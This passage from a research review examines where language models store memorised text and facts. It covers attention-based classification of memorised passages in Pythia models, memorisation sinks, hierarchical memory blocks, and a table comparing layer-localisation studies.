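Researchers treated the attention weights of Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters as pictures and trained small image classifiers to sort them. The classifiers distinguished guessed, recalled and non-memorised passages with F1 scores of at least 89% for each class. With the older categories of recited, reconstructed and recollected text, the lowest score was 65%. In particular, passages with few copies did not have a distinctive attention pattern.

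Dentan and colleagues then traced which attention weights the classifiers relied on. In the largest, 36-layer model, guessed passages stood out most at layer 6, and non-memorised passages stood out in the middle layers. Recalled passages stood out in the last layers, where tokens attended to the few tokens just before them. On this account, Stoehr and colleagues found memorisation in lower layers because 54% of their passages were code, which is often easy to guess, while Menta and colleagues disrupted the late connections that recalled passages need.

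The distinction is useful, but the evidence for localisation is indirect. A passage with a repeated phrase produces a recognisable attention pattern whether or not the model has trained on it, so the signal at layer 6 may reflect predictable text rather than memory. Dentan and colleagues did not test this by switching off the layers, and they left out the feed-forward parts. Eichin and colleagues excluded code and obvious repetition and still found that memorised passages were most sensitive to lower layers, so code cannot fully explain the lower-layer results.

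### Building the separation in

If ordinary models stored memories separately from general abilities, removing the memories should be easy. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested this in *Memorization Sinks* by training two models on children's stories. Each model trained on 20,000 unrepeated stories and 100 stories repeated 128 times each. The repeated stories were ordinary for one model and had random tokens attached for the other. They then searched for the neurons responsible for the repeated text and switched them off. One search method removed the random tokens with little damage but struggled with the ordinary stories. Another damaged the model's general ability more when removing ordinary stories than when removing random tokens.

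This matters for experiments with noisy labels, because a false label may resemble the random tokens more than natural text. The timing also differed, in that the error on the repeated ordinary stories fell together with the error on new stories, so there was no period of generalisation followed by one of memorisation.

Forcing repeated and unrepeated text to train different neurons did not solve the problem. The model generalised worse, and removing the neurons assigned to repeated text still harmed its performance on new stories, because the remaining neurons had come to depend on the removed ones.

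Memorisation sinks are a subtler version of the example-tied dropout that Maini and colleagues used for images. In the small experiments, 70% of the feed-forward neurons in every layer are active for all text. The remaining 30% form a pool, and a given document activates the same part of it each time it appears. Most other documents don't activate those neurons, so details of one document can build up there, while the shared neurons learn from all documents. After training, the researchers remove the whole pool.

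They also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text with some repeated stories. Removing the pool closed at least half of the gap in error between repeated and new stories. Performance on new stories was about as good as after ordinary training. The method depends on recognising copies of the same document, though it tolerated mistakes in up to 10% of cases. It also left some memorisation in the shared neurons.

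Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, built a separate store for rare knowledge. They sorted 3.2 billion documents by topic into 16 groups, then kept splitting each group into 16 until the fourth level had 65,536 groups. Every group can have its own block of extra feed-forward weights. For each document or question, the model loads only the blocks for the matching groups, so unrelated text does not overwrite those blocks.

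The largest gains were on rare facts. In one test, models had to give the atomic numbers of elements. On the fifth of elements mentioned least often in its training data, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right. With memory blocks that added about 10% to the weights in use, it got 83% right. On a wider set of knowledge tests, the accuracy of a model with 160 million parameters rose from 34.1% to 40.3%.

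A question about an element's atomic number has one right answer, so storing a rare fact should help here. The result suggests that an ordinary model of this size fails to retain many such facts, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from keeping the memory separate. The memory banks add billions of parameters, although the model uses only a few of them at a time, and a larger store could help even if it weren't separate.

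Both designs show that a model can keep much of its specific knowledge in known places and still generalise. They are not evidence that ordinary models do this on their own. Ghosal and colleagues changed the training method because searching for the right neurons after training worked poorly. Their sinks are spread across every layer, so the successful separation was between groups of neurons, not between early and late layers.

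### Does any pattern survive?

| Study | Kind of memory | Method | Model | Layers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | Text patterns | Finding the text that activates each key | 16 layers | All; surface patterns in 1–9, topics in 10–16 |
| Meng and colleagues | Facts | Restoring states after adding noise | 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers | Middle, peaking at 15; also the last layers at the final token |
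| Dai and colleagues | Facts | Scoring neurons at the blank | BERT, 12 layers | Top |
| Haviv and colleagues | Idioms and facts | Following retrieval through the layers | BERT and GPT-2 | Early retrieval, later gain in confidence |
| Stoehr and colleagues | Passages | Gradients | 125 million parameters, 12 layers | Lower, with one prominent head in layer 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Passages | Copying states between paired models | 160 million parameters, 12 layers | Spread out; largest differences in 1, 3 and 4 |
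| Menta and colleagues | Passages | Switching off attention | 1.3–12 billion parameters | Last quarter |
| Dentan and colleagues | Guessed and recalled passages | Classifying attention weights | 2.8–12 billion parameters | Guessed: lower; recalled: last |

Methods for locating where information enters the computation tend to identify early or middle layers, while methods for studying how the model produces its output tend to identify late ones. A model that retrieves information fairly early and turns it into exact words later would give both results. This explanation fits the work on facts reasonably well, but it is more speculative for passages because nobody has tested both steps on the same recalled text.

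"Late layers memorise" also means something different for each kind of memory. Thousands of a model's training documents may state that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, so the fact adds almost nothing to the model's counterfactual memorisation of any one document. Researchers test whether a model has learned a fact by rewording the question, which in other experiments would count as a test of generalisation. Finding the fact in late layers would therefore be weak evidence about whether memorisation comes after generalisation.

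Reciting a memorised passage takes dozens of predictions in a row, and general language ability can supply many of them. A layer might therefore be essential for predicting a rare name but irrelevant to predicting the comma after it. A memorised false label is a single prediction that contradicts what the model would otherwise answer, so late layers may have to override a correct answer. Recalling a fact such as the capital of Ireland involves no such conflict.

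The paired models that Huang and colleagues trained would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could add invented facts, new passages and falsely labelled reviews to the treatment model's data, then swap blocks of layers with the control model, as Dankers and Titov did after fine-tuning. Because all three would be tested in the same model with the same method, any remaining difference in depth would be much more likely to come from the kind of memory.
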